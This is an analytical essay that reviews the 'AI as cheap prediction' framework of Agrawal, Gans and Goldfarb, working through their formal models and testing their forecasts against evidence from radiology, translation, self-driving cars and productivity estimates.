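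Old forecasts are hard to judge partly because their wording is vague. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were. Hardly any study includes a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year, that would show which forecasts were easy.

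Reviewers who start from a list of forecasts also can't score developments missing from it. Kott and Perconti consider this a more profound limitation than any difficulty their judges had. It matters a great deal for the cheap-input framing because the uses that forecasters missed, such as broadcasting for radio, were often the biggest. Of the reviewers who rate lists, only Funk counted any omissions, finding twice as many missed successes as correct picks.

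## How does the cheap-prediction account of AI work?

The Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote their reasoning about AI as equations, so readers can check which assumptions support their forecast that human judgment will gain value. Few people who forecast the uses of the telephone or the laser wrote their reasoning down this way.

The simplest version is the 2018 model by Agrawal and colleagues. A person chooses between a safe action, which always yields S, and a risky one, which yields R in a good state of the world and r in a bad one, where R > S > r. The two states are equally likely, and the average of R and r is below S, so a person with no further information chooses the safe action.

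A prediction is a signal about the state. With probability e the machine reveals which state will occur, so e = 0 means no machine and e = 1 means a perfect one. Judgment is finding out what the risky action is actually worth. In the good state, the action may have a hidden opportunity that makes it worth more than R, or a hidden cost that makes it worth less, and a person with good judgment notices these.

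### An ice-cream van

Suppose an ice-cream seller can park at her usual pitch, which earns $100 in any weather, or at the beach, which earns $140 in sun and $20 in rain. Half of the days are sunny, so the beach averages $80 and she stays at her pitch. A perfect weather forecast would be worth an average of $20 a day to her, because she could go to the beach on sunny days and earn $40 more.

A sunny beach would be worth $220 to her on a quarter of days, because she would meet the organisers of a festival she wants to work at. On another quarter it would be worth only $60, because her regular customers would feel let down on a hot day. She learns which kind of day it is only by stopping to think.

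Without a forecast, she would not go to the beach anyway, so noticing the cost is worth nothing. Noticing the opportunity raises the beach's average to $120, which is $20 better than her pitch. This happens one day in four, so noticing the opportunity is worth an average of $5 a day. With a perfect forecast, she goes to the beach whenever it is sunny, so noticing the opportunity no longer changes what she does. Noticing the cost saves her $40 on one day in eight, which also averages $5 a day.

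| What she can notice | Worth per day, no forecast | Worth per day, perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden opportunities only | $5 | $0 |
| Hidden costs only | $0 | $5 |
| Both | $5 | $5 |
| Both, if a rainy beach earns $0 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Both, if a rainy beach earns $40 | $7.50 | $5 |

Better prediction therefore substitutes for judgment about hidden opportunities and complements judgment about hidden costs. For somebody equally good at both kinds of judgment, better prediction raises the value of judgment only if S − r > 2(R − S), that is, if the possible loss is more than twice the possible gain. In the table, this condition holds when a rainy beach earns nothing but not when it earns $40. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that "not all human judgment will be a complement to AI".

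Their 2018 model treats judgment as an ability that people simply have. In the 2019 model by Agrawal and colleagues, judgment takes time, and a person has to think about each state separately. Suppose the beach pays either $140 or $20 in each kind of weather, with even odds, and the seller must think to find out which. If the delay costs her more than about 17 per cent of her earnings, she doesn't think about it, even with a forecast. If it costs between 6 and 17 per cent, she thinks only when she has a forecast, because she then has to consider only the coming weather, so the forecast makes her judgment worth using. Below 6 per cent, she would think about both kinds of weather even without a forecast. The forecast then halves her thinking, so prediction and judgment become substitutes.

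The economists sum this up by saying that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult. Their proof also requires that judgment not be too easy.

### When the machine decides alone

A machine can make a decision on its own when somebody can write the judgment down in advance. Agrawal and colleagues suggest sorting situations by how often they arise. In common situations, people already know the best action, so a programmer can pair it with a prediction. In very rare situations, no good prediction exists, so the best option is a default rule, which a machine can also follow. People handle the situations in between, which the machine can recognise but for which nobody has yet worked out the right action.

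This result is surprising if you expect people to keep the hardest work. The economists offer it as speculation, and it depends on the default being good enough. A rule that works on average may still give terrible results in a case that a person would have recognised as unusual.

People also hand over decisions that they would make better themselves. In the 2018 paper, a person who watches over many decisions judges each of them less well, so the person does better to concentrate on those where judgment matters most and accept the machine's answer in the rest. The person keeps formal authority over all the decisions, but the machine has what the economists call real authority over some of them. If high-stakes cases become more common, the person concentrates on a narrower range of cases and leaves more to the machine.

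The division of work between people and machines also shifts over time. Whenever a person overrules the machine because of a hidden drawback, the machine can learn from that example. But Agrawal and colleagues note that some events are too rare to supply examples, privacy keeps some data out of reach, and workers who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to sabotage the training.

### Why should judgment gain value?

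With the model in view, the argument that Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb made in 2016 can be set out as premises:

1. Progress in AI makes prediction cheap.
2. A prediction is worth nothing until somebody knows what the possible outcomes are worth.
3. When prediction gets cheaper, people make more decisions that need this knowledge.
4. Only people can supply it.
5. So demand for human judgment rises.

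Readers objected in 2016 that software which predicts a driver's decisions replaces the driver's judgment. This objection doesn't weaken the claim that prediction is getting cheap, and driving is one of the best examples of that change.

Predictions also still need judgment, but this no longer helps the worker. A driver who brakes for a ball in the road has already decided that the child who may be chasing it matters more than a few lost seconds. Software that learns to predict her braking copies that decision too. Once her judgment has been recorded, the software can use it on millions of later journeys without anyone paying for it again.

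Cheaper prediction may also lead to more decisions, though a reader of the 2016 article doubted this for medicine. According to the article, cheap diagnosis would find more treatable illness, which would bring more choices about treatment and more need for ethics and emotional support. The reader replied that early diagnosis would mean fewer emergencies and hopeless cases, and so fewer agonising choices. Both effects are plausible, and the price of a diagnosis doesn't show which is larger.

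The fourth premise fails for driving because nobody has to sit at the wheel and judge. Agrawal and colleagues defended the premise in 2019 on the ground that an AI had no way to work out what people value, except through simple experiments in closed settings. But a driving system doesn't need to know what people value if it can copy what they do. The economists' own account of self-driving cars also contradicts the premise. They say driving can be automated because it is fairly easy to describe what a car should do in each situation, once software can tell which situation it is in.

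So the conclusion holds only for judgment that people cannot write down and machines cannot learn from examples, which is a much narrower claim than the article's. One reader offered a different reason to keep people involved. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of surviving with a very expensive treatment, and the software advises against it because most patients in that position decline. If the family later hears of somebody who survived, they will blame the company behind the software, and perhaps sue. Having a doctor talk the choice through with them may be cheaper. That seems right, but the doctor is there mostly to take responsibility, and could do that while agreeing with the machine every time.

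### Is thinking more than prediction?

The driving objection is that machines can take over more of a decision than the economists allowed, but two management scholars, Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, think machines can take over much less. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), they argue that important decisions rarely follow from existing data. They read the Toronto economists as describing a chain from data to information to prediction to decision, and reply that data only describe the past. In their view, people get beyond the past by forming a theory of what causes what, then running experiments that produce new data.

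Felin and Holweg's main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that humans would never fly. In 1903, the year the Wright brothers succeeded, the *New York Times* guessed that powered flight was one to ten million years away. The Wrights asked why birds stay up and why earlier machines had crashed. They split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to measure the lift of different wing shapes. Felin and Holweg also argue that a language model trained on everything written by 1633 would have produced answers that contradicted Galileo, because most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

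They admit that they picked the aeroplane because it suits their argument, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or a delusion. This matters a lot for a forecaster, since most people who hold out against the evidence turn out to be wrong.

Felin and Holweg's claims about AI have held up poorly. In their article, published online on 3 December 2024, they wrote that a language model cannot reason or solve new problems, and cited François Chollet's abstraction and reasoning corpus, a set of puzzles for which memorised answers are no help. Later that month ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on these puzzles, announced that OpenAI's model o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on them within the set computing budget, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing.

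Language models can now do some of the theory building that Felin and Holweg reserve for people. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), individual models matched and sometimes beat the average human scientist on several theory-building tasks. The models also dropped theories more readily when new evidence came in, but the human theories predicted more for their complexity. This evidence is direct, though it comes from a small set of tasks, all about the effects of race and gender. Felin and Holweg acknowledge in a footnote that future systems might replicate the human ability to build theories.

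Firms might let AI make decisions even if it could not reason about causes. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, an essay introducing a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, argues that managers will delegate tasks to AI where they can measure its performance, whether or not those tasks need the deepest reasoning.

The economists can also reply that they claimed prediction had become cheap and never equated it with thinking. The 2018 paper states that machine learning does not establish causal relationships, and in 2019 the economists took no position on whether prediction is the core of human intelligence.

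These replies leave part of the objection unanswered, because that part doesn't depend on what AI can do. The 2018 and 2019 models start with a fixed list of possible actions and states. The ice-cream seller chooses between the pitch and the beach, and no forecast or amount of thought in the model will lead her to sell hot chocolate. The Wright brothers added an action to the list, which nobody in these models can do.

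### Bicycles for the mind

The economists have since put something like that ability into their theory. Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, borrow the phrase for a model of computers and AI as tools. A person improves a piece of work in rounds, such as the drafts of a design, and three abilities matter:

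- **Implementation skill:** carrying out an improvement, such as doing the calculations and drawing the part.
- **Opportunity judgment:** seeing that there is something to improve. The work stops when the person sees nothing more to do.
- **Payoff judgment:** knowing what to do with a result, as when a doctor who has a diagnosis knows which treatment fits.

A tool raises the chance that an improvement succeeds or reduces the work it takes, and people respond by putting in less effort. In the model, the tool always substitutes for implementation skill. Under the economists' wage formula, a worker with half the skill gets twice the boost from the tool.

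Opportunity judgment, the skill of spotting possible improvements, always becomes more valuable when a tool makes each improvement worth more. If each improvement is worth M after costs, and the person spots another with probability γ, the whole job is worth γM/(1 − γ), ignoring the delay between improvements. If a tool raises M from $10 to $15, the job's value rises from $10 to $15 for a designer with γ = 0.5 and from $40 to $60 for one with γ = 0.8. The better designer gains $20, four times as much as the other.

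Payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do with a success, becomes more valuable only if the work succeeds more often with the tool than without it. It may not, because people who have a tool try less hard. Suppose a success is worth $100 to someone who knows how to use it, and the success rate falls from 80 to 75 per cent because the worker puts in much less effort. The worker may still be better off overall because the tool saves a lot of time. But the value of being ten percentage points likelier to know what to do with a success falls from $8 to $7.50 a round.

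This revision is larger than it looks, because the economists had used "judgment" to mean payoff judgment since their formal models, and that kind may now lose value. Opportunity judgment, which always gains value, is new and differs from the hidden opportunities of the 2018 model. The ice-cream seller who noticed the festival was learning more about a trip already on her list, while opportunity judgment means noticing that there is something to do at all.

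The word "always" also depends on the assumption that a person spots improvements equally often with and without the tool, as Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote. But their introduction describes generative AI (systems that produce text or images) as providing "aspects of both types of judgment". A chatbot that reads a draft and suggests what to fix does some of the spotting. If it does so equally well for everyone, the designer with γ = 0.8 loses much of her advantage, which is the driving objection again.

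One of the model's two forecasts is that better tools first narrow differences in workers' earnings and later widen them, as long as workers differ enough in implementation skill to begin with. Weaker implementers catch up early on, and then the people who spot more opportunities pull ahead.

The other forecast is that better tools may make full automation less likely. An automated system works with judgment fixed in advance, so it finds fewer opportunities than a person who can adapt, and the loss compounds over the rounds. If the designer finds another improvement 80 per cent of the time and the system 72 per cent, the system has to earn about 56 per cent more per round to match her. Better tools raise what she earns per round, which raises the amount the system must earn to match her.

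But in the model a better tool improves only the person's work, while the automated system's success rate, running cost and share of human judgment stay the same. In practice the tool often uses the same software that the automated system would, so both improve together. In the example, raising the system's success rate from 72 to 80 per cent removes the 56 per cent handicap. The choice then depends on how well the person and the system each do a round of work and what it costs.

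## How well has the cheap-prediction account done since 2016?

The three Toronto economists attached few dates or numbers to their forecasts about AI. But in the 2016 article by Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb, and in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018), they did commit themselves to several claims that a reader can check:

- People will use more prediction, including for tasks such as driving that nobody used to treat as prediction.
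- Skill at making predictions will lose value.
- Skill at judgment will gain value.
- People will still have work to do with medical images, at least for some years.
- A retailer that could predict demand well enough might send customers goods before they order them.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Gans, who was there, found the argument compelling at the time and recalls that nobody on stage objected.

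The ten years have now passed. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models in its radiology department, and The Decoder reports that the department grew from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to over 400. Mousa puts the rise in radiologists' pay since 2015 at 48 per cent, but American prices rose by about a third over the same years, so the real gain is about a tenth.

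Hinton has since conceded that he spoke too broadly. He told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

He has a point about image analysis. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist supported by AI matched the usual two, with 44 per cent less screen reading. A British trial that replaced the second reader with AI found equal performance with 46 per cent less human reading. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) covers both trials and adds that a radiologist remained accountable throughout. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first EU clearance for software that closes a breast-screening case without a radiologist seeing it. The clearance covers only clearly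 normal images in organised screening. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Vara's main study tested a different way of using the software.

The economists did better than Hinton. Their 2018 book lists five roles that people would keep: choosing the image, using images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overriding the machine, "perhaps based on information unavailable to the machine". Gans now quotes this passage with some satisfaction. But the economists left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill these roles, so the passage would have been consistent with a collapse in radiologists' jobs. Also, someone who overrides the machine because they know more about the patient is making a better prediction, not exercising judgment in the economists' sense.

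Mousa gives three reasons why radiologists did so well. Models often do worse in a new hospital than in tests, by as much as 20 percentage points. Regulators and insurers resist software that works alone. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. One of Mousa's readers objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little besides interpret images, which seems a fair point given the study's age.

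The legal obstacles to replacing radiologists probably matter most. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and some malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself. Nobody could have inferred the billing rule from the price of prediction. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks hospitals "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and disagrees.

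Demand for scans rose, as the cheap-input framing implies. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read scans faster, and the typical wait for a report on an emergency patient fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per thousand insured Americans rose by 60 per cent. Cheaper scans also raise demand for the people who take them. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, counts about 600 fewer imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area than is normal for a labour market of its size, though he runs a training programme for them.

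Even where doctors adopted software early, its accuracy wasn't the reason. Medicare began paying about $7 extra for each computer-aided mammogram in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists were using the software to read about 74 per cent of American mammograms. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) recounts that large studies found no gain in diagnostic accuracy. Medicare dropped the extra payment in 2018.

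### What radiologists do with a machine's advice

The last of the book's five roles was overriding the machine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists do this. They hired 227 radiologists to read old chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image and sometimes also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

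The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought the radiologists' estimates 4 per cent closer to the specialists'. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. It made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was unsure.

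Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes, which some invented numbers can illustrate. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the odds of disease at one to one. The AI's reading, taken by itself, favours disease by four to one. But both readings come from the same picture, so she has already counted much of the AI's evidence. Suppose the new information in its reading should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which gives a 60 per cent chance of disease. Her first mistake is to overlook the overlap and start from the full factor of four. Her second is to trust the AI too little and give its evidence half weight, which in the arithmetic of odds means taking the square root of four. So she doubles her odds and reaches 67 per cent, moving too far towards the AI's reading even though she underrates it.

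Given these mistakes, the researchers conclude that a hospital should assign most patients to either a radiologist or the AI, not both. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019, and a newer one would presumably be assigned more patients. Better training might help the radiologists too, because many more patients would benefit from having both a radiologist and the AI if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

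In this study, judgment in the economists' narrow sense is a single ratio, the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed disease. A radiologist who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm should order a follow-up whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20 per cent. A hospital could set that ratio once and build it into the software.

### Do people and AI together beat AI alone?

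In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when people alone outperformed the AI and hurt when the AI alone did better. In a separate 2024 trial, 50 American doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, while GPT-4 on its own scored about 90.

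AI has improved a great deal since then, so it now beats people at more tasks, and adding a person to such tasks tends to make the results worse. This is evidence against the version of "judgment is a complement" in which an expert checks the machine's answer. It is weaker evidence against the economists' formal claim, because a diagnostic puzzle has a right answer and involves no trade-offs to weigh.

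A trial in Kenya supports the account better. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser and found no average effect on their results. Owners who had been doing well gained around 15 per cent, while those who had been doing badly lost around 8 per cent. The better owners may plausibly have known which advice to take, though that ability could be general competence rather than judgment.

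Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb themselves chose a worse example in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), an article for the June issue of the IMF's magazine that compared two studies. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI raised the output of novices in a call centre by 34 per cent and barely changed that of experienced staff. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that AI raised the output of the top tenth of scientists in an industrial laboratory by 81 per cent and did little for the weaker ones. The economists attributed the difference to judgment. They argued that call-centre workers differ in how well they predict the right reply, which the AI can supply, whereas scientists differ in how well they pick out the AI's promising suggestions.

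Toner-Rodgers's paper appeared in November 2024 and drew a lot of praise. On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research itself, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from its preprint server. The economists' article is dated June 2025 but does not mention this, probably because the magazine had already gone to press. Half of their comparison therefore no longer counts as evidence. The other half, the call-centre result, still stands, but judgment mattered less there.

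### Translation

One of the framing's best results comes from machine translation. In 2014 eBay introduced its own translation system for Spanish-speaking buyers in Latin America. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu (2019) compared American sellers' exports to those countries with their exports elsewhere, before and after the change, and found that the new system raised exports by 10.9 per cent. The gain was larger for listings with longer titles, where there was more to translate. Buyers already had free machine translation, so the change was in quality rather than price. The result still fits the framing if you count better quality at the same price as a price cut, as economists normally do.

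For translators the effect went the other way. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared local labour markets in the United States and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that the country would otherwise have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36 per cent of the translators who replied said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43 per cent said their income from translation had fallen. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so the shares in the whole profession are probably lower.

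Many translators now correct machine output instead of translating from scratch. The economists expected this kind of checking to gain value, and there is more of it than before, but agencies usually pay less per word for it.

Gans argues that because radiology looked like the job most at risk from cheap prediction, its survival should make people more confident that AI will not displace other workers. Translators show why this doesn't follow. Hardly any law requires a human translator's signature on a web page or a product manual, and a bad translation of either rarely leads to a lawsuit. A forecaster who applied the 2016 method to both jobs would have called both mostly prediction and expected both to shrink.

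### Driving

The 2016 article gave no date for self-driving cars, but people in the industry did. That September, John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years.

Google started its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in a suburb of Phoenix in October 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. By early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Uber's customers were taking roughly 270 million trips a week worldwide at about that time, or nearly 700 for every Waymo ride. Waymo's own researchers found that its cars had about 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had on similar roads.

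The economists were right that engineers would turn driving into a prediction problem, but the article made the method sound simpler than it was. Waymo's researchers tried training software to copy human drivers and reported in 2018 that 30 million examples were not enough. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lanes, so software that only copies them doesn't learn how to recover. The researchers added artificial mishaps to the training examples, along with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Engineers had to decide how large those penalties should be, which is judgment in the economists' sense, but they had to do it only once.

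Putting good driving software on the street also required permits, depots and remote staff to provide guidance when the software was uncertain. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service a year later.

### Waiting for the rest of the system

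In *Power and Prediction*, published in November 2022, the economists conceded that their first book was incomplete because it had concentrated on how better prediction affects a decision. They had since seen many firms gain little from adding AI to an existing routine, because the large gains come when a firm redesigns the whole system around it. They compared AI to factory electrification and called the period before the redesign "the Between Times". One of their success stories was Verafin, a Newfoundland company that sells fraud-detection software to banks and that Nasdaq bought for $2.75 billion. Banks had always relied on predictions of fraud, so they could use better ones without changing much else.

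Their idea of shipping goods before customers order them shows the problem. In the UX Magazine interview, Gans says Amazon could probably already guess some of what customers need, so prediction isn't the main obstacle. But Amazon would have to rebuild its logistics, and he isn't sure people would want the service.

Gans also explains why such opportunities are hard to find. Airport terminals are full of shops and seats because travellers can't predict how long the journey and the security queue will take, so they arrive early. Private terminals are sparse because their passengers don't have to wait. A hospital that keeps a patient in for another night of observation is likewise using a bed to wait for information. Better prediction could replace such arrangements, but Gans admits that he doesn't know where the hidden uncertainty lies in any given company or whether it is worth removing.

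The concession improves the account a lot, but it came from the history of electricity and from watching firms struggle. It also missed how quickly people would take up AI they could use at home without redesigning anything. About two weeks after the book came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users within two months. Companies were slower, and Gans complains that many told their staff not to use it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly finds that, across the economy, adoption has run ahead of measurable effects on work. The main exception it reports is a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

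### Would any outcome have counted against it?

Gans was surprised by how well large language models handle language, but he says they are "still prediction", and he is right. The account can also explain each of the cases above. On this account, translators lost work because machine prediction replaces human prediction, while radiologists kept theirs because prediction is only part of the job. Novices in the call centre gained because the AI supplied the predictions they lacked, and the best scientists in the laboratory gained because they had the judgment to use them. But the account explains the laboratory result as easily as the others, even though MIT doesn't trust the data behind it, so its fit with these cases is weak evidence that it is correct.

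Part of the trouble is that the meaning of "judgment" has widened. In the formal models it means working out what outcomes are worth. In the interview, Gans says it comes from experience, understanding the broader picture and other things an engineer can't easily program. If judgment is whatever software can't yet do, the claim that it stays human is true by definition. Gans's version does fit the fall in jobs for the youngest workers, who have the least experience. But Jones worries that AI is taking over the routine work that beginners used to learn from. If that is right, fewer people will have this kind of judgment later.

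The economists could turn their account into a real forecast by saying, before anyone runs a trial, whether workers in a given job differ mainly in prediction or mainly in judgment, and so whether AI will help the weakest or the strongest more. They come close in their 2025 article, where they say that workers differ mainly in prediction in customer service, and mainly in judgment in scientific research, medical diagnosis and strategic planning. The early evidence on diagnosis isn't encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues note that in a later analysis of their chest X-ray data, neither radiologists' characteristics nor their skill predicted how much the AI helped them.

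| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will replace radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | Right for reading some scans, wrong for jobs | Far too large | Wrong | Mistook one task for the whole job |
| People will use prediction for new tasks (2016) | Right | Gave no figure | Gave no date | Right about driving, missed language |
| Skill at prediction will lose value (2016) | Right for translators, wrong so far for radiologists | Gave no figure | Gave no date | Missed the part that law and billing play |
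| Judgment will gain value (2016) | Unclear | Gave no figure | Gave no date | Meaning of "judgment" shifted |
| People will keep roles in medical imaging (2018) | Right | Gave no figure | Right so far | Right about the roles, left open who would fill them |
| Large gains need redesigned systems (2022) | Right for firms so far | Gave no figure | Too early to tell | Missed chatbots that people use on their own |

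Hinton has the worst row in the table, partly because he was the only one of these forecasters who gave a deadline.

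## How much growth does the cost-saving method forecast from AI?

The Toronto economists gave few numbers, but others have used the reasoning behind the social saving to forecast how much AI will add to national income. The best-known forecast, by the MIT economist Acemoglu (2024), is one of the lowest. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the gain at 0.71 per cent, and people still cite both figures.

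Because he relied on Hulten's theorem, Acemoglu needed only the share of the economy that AI affects and the proportion of cost it saves there. He built these from four numbers:

1. AI can affect 20 per cent of American work. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 rate 19,265 job tasks by how much of each AI could do. Acemoglu counted only tasks where the answer was more than half, and weighted occupations by their total pay.
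2. Firms will find AI profitable for 23 per cent of that work. This comes from a study of computer vision, which compared what a system costs with what it saves. Multiplying 20 per cent by 23 per cent gives 4.6 per cent of the economy.
3. AI saves 27 per cent of the labour cost of a task. This is the average of a writing experiment, in which ChatGPT cut the time by 40 per cent, and the call-centre study, where the average gain was 14 per cent.
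4. Labour makes up 53.5 per cent of the cost of the affected work. Multiplying 27 per cent by 53.5 per cent gives a saving of 14.4 per cent of total cost.

Out of every $100 of national income, $4.60 pays for tasks that firms will find worth giving to AI. AI saves 14.4 per cent of that $4.60, or about 66 cents, which is 0.66 per cent of national income.

Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the experiments covered easy tasks with a clear measure of success. He classed about 27 per cent of the exposed work as hard, such as advising or diagnosing, and assumed that AI would save only 7 per cent of the labour cost there, which lowers the gain to 0.53 per cent. The 7 per cent is a guess, which he set at half the call-centre figure.

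### Which of the four numbers still hold?

Only labour's share of costs has held up. The 27 per cent saving is based on tools available by the end of 2022. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in early 2025 that AI made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. A year later it thought AI was probably speeding them up, but it couldn't measure by how much in its new experiment, partly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI (METR, 2026).

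The exposure figure of 20 per cent depends on GPT-4's estimates of what AI could do, and leaves out every task where AI could do half or less. The 23 per cent depends on the price of AI, which has since fallen fast. According to Stanford's AI Index, a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, with a median of 50-fold.

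A 50-fold fall in a year is a fall of 98 per cent. Acemoglu also tried a fall of 10 per cent a year in the cost of computer vision, which he called quite aggressive, and it raised his ten-year gain only to about 0.9 per cent. The fall he assumed was much slower than the one that happened, though he has a point that firms also pay for data, programming and checking, so the whole cost of using AI falls by less than the cost of computing.

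Use of AI and spending on it have both grown rapidly. Google reported that its services processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024, 480 trillion a year later and 1.3 quadrillion by October 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. These figures don't show that demand for AI is elastic, even though total spending in the bus example rose after a price cut only when the elasticity of demand was above 1. Many customers moved to newer models that cost more than the old ones and use many more tokens per answer because they write out long chains of reasoning. The price series holds quality fixed and the usage series doesn't, so dividing one by the other doesn't give an elasticity.

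### The same formula with other numbers

Aghion and Bunel (*AI and Growth*, 2024) repeated the multiplication with their own reading of the evidence. They took exposure from a study of workers' abilities instead of their tasks. They also assumed that computing costs would keep falling by 22 per cent a year, and included a programming experiment that Acemoglu had left out of his main estimate.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
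|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of it where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

None of these disagreements is huge, but multiplied together they produce a forecast ten times as high, about 0.68 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel consider anything from 0.07 to 1.24 plausible.

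Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated still higher growth in November 2025. It had Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude put the time saved at about 80 per cent. Anthropic calculated that if the whole economy adopted such models within ten years and they never improved, total factor productivity would grow by an extra 1.1 percentage points a year and output per hour by an extra 1.8. But Claude couldn't see the time people spent checking its work after the conversation ended. The Decoder reports that when Anthropic later allowed for how often Claude fails at a task, its estimate fell by half. *AI Economics* (2026) points out that Anthropic and Acemoglu use the same accounting framework, so the gap between their estimates comes from their inputs.

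Other estimates fall in between. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD study that models many industries, gives 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for total factor productivity. Haskel and Corrado report that published estimates for output per hour range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year, mostly from this kind of task accounting. Haskel has also made estimates based on firms' investment in software, data and other intangibles. According to a lecture summary from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, that method gives up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

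The early data are largely inconclusive. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that by mid-2025 American output per hour was about 1.9 per cent above its pre-pandemic trend. That is more than Acemoglu expected from AI in a decade, but many things besides AI can affect productivity in two and a half years.

His formula also has a ceiling. If AI could do every task profitably and at no cost, the first three numbers would each be 100 per cent, and the one-time gain would be 53.5 per cent, or about 4.4 per cent a year over ten years. Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, so this is not a serious forecast of a world in which machines do all the work. But it does mean that no choice of inputs can produce explosive growth, so people who expect it need a different model.

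### Cheap code

Programming is the best current test of the method, because AI has made code cheaper faster than almost anything else. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes earlier phases of digital technology as lowering the cost of storing information, running business processes and communicating, and the current phase as lowering the cost of producing software itself.

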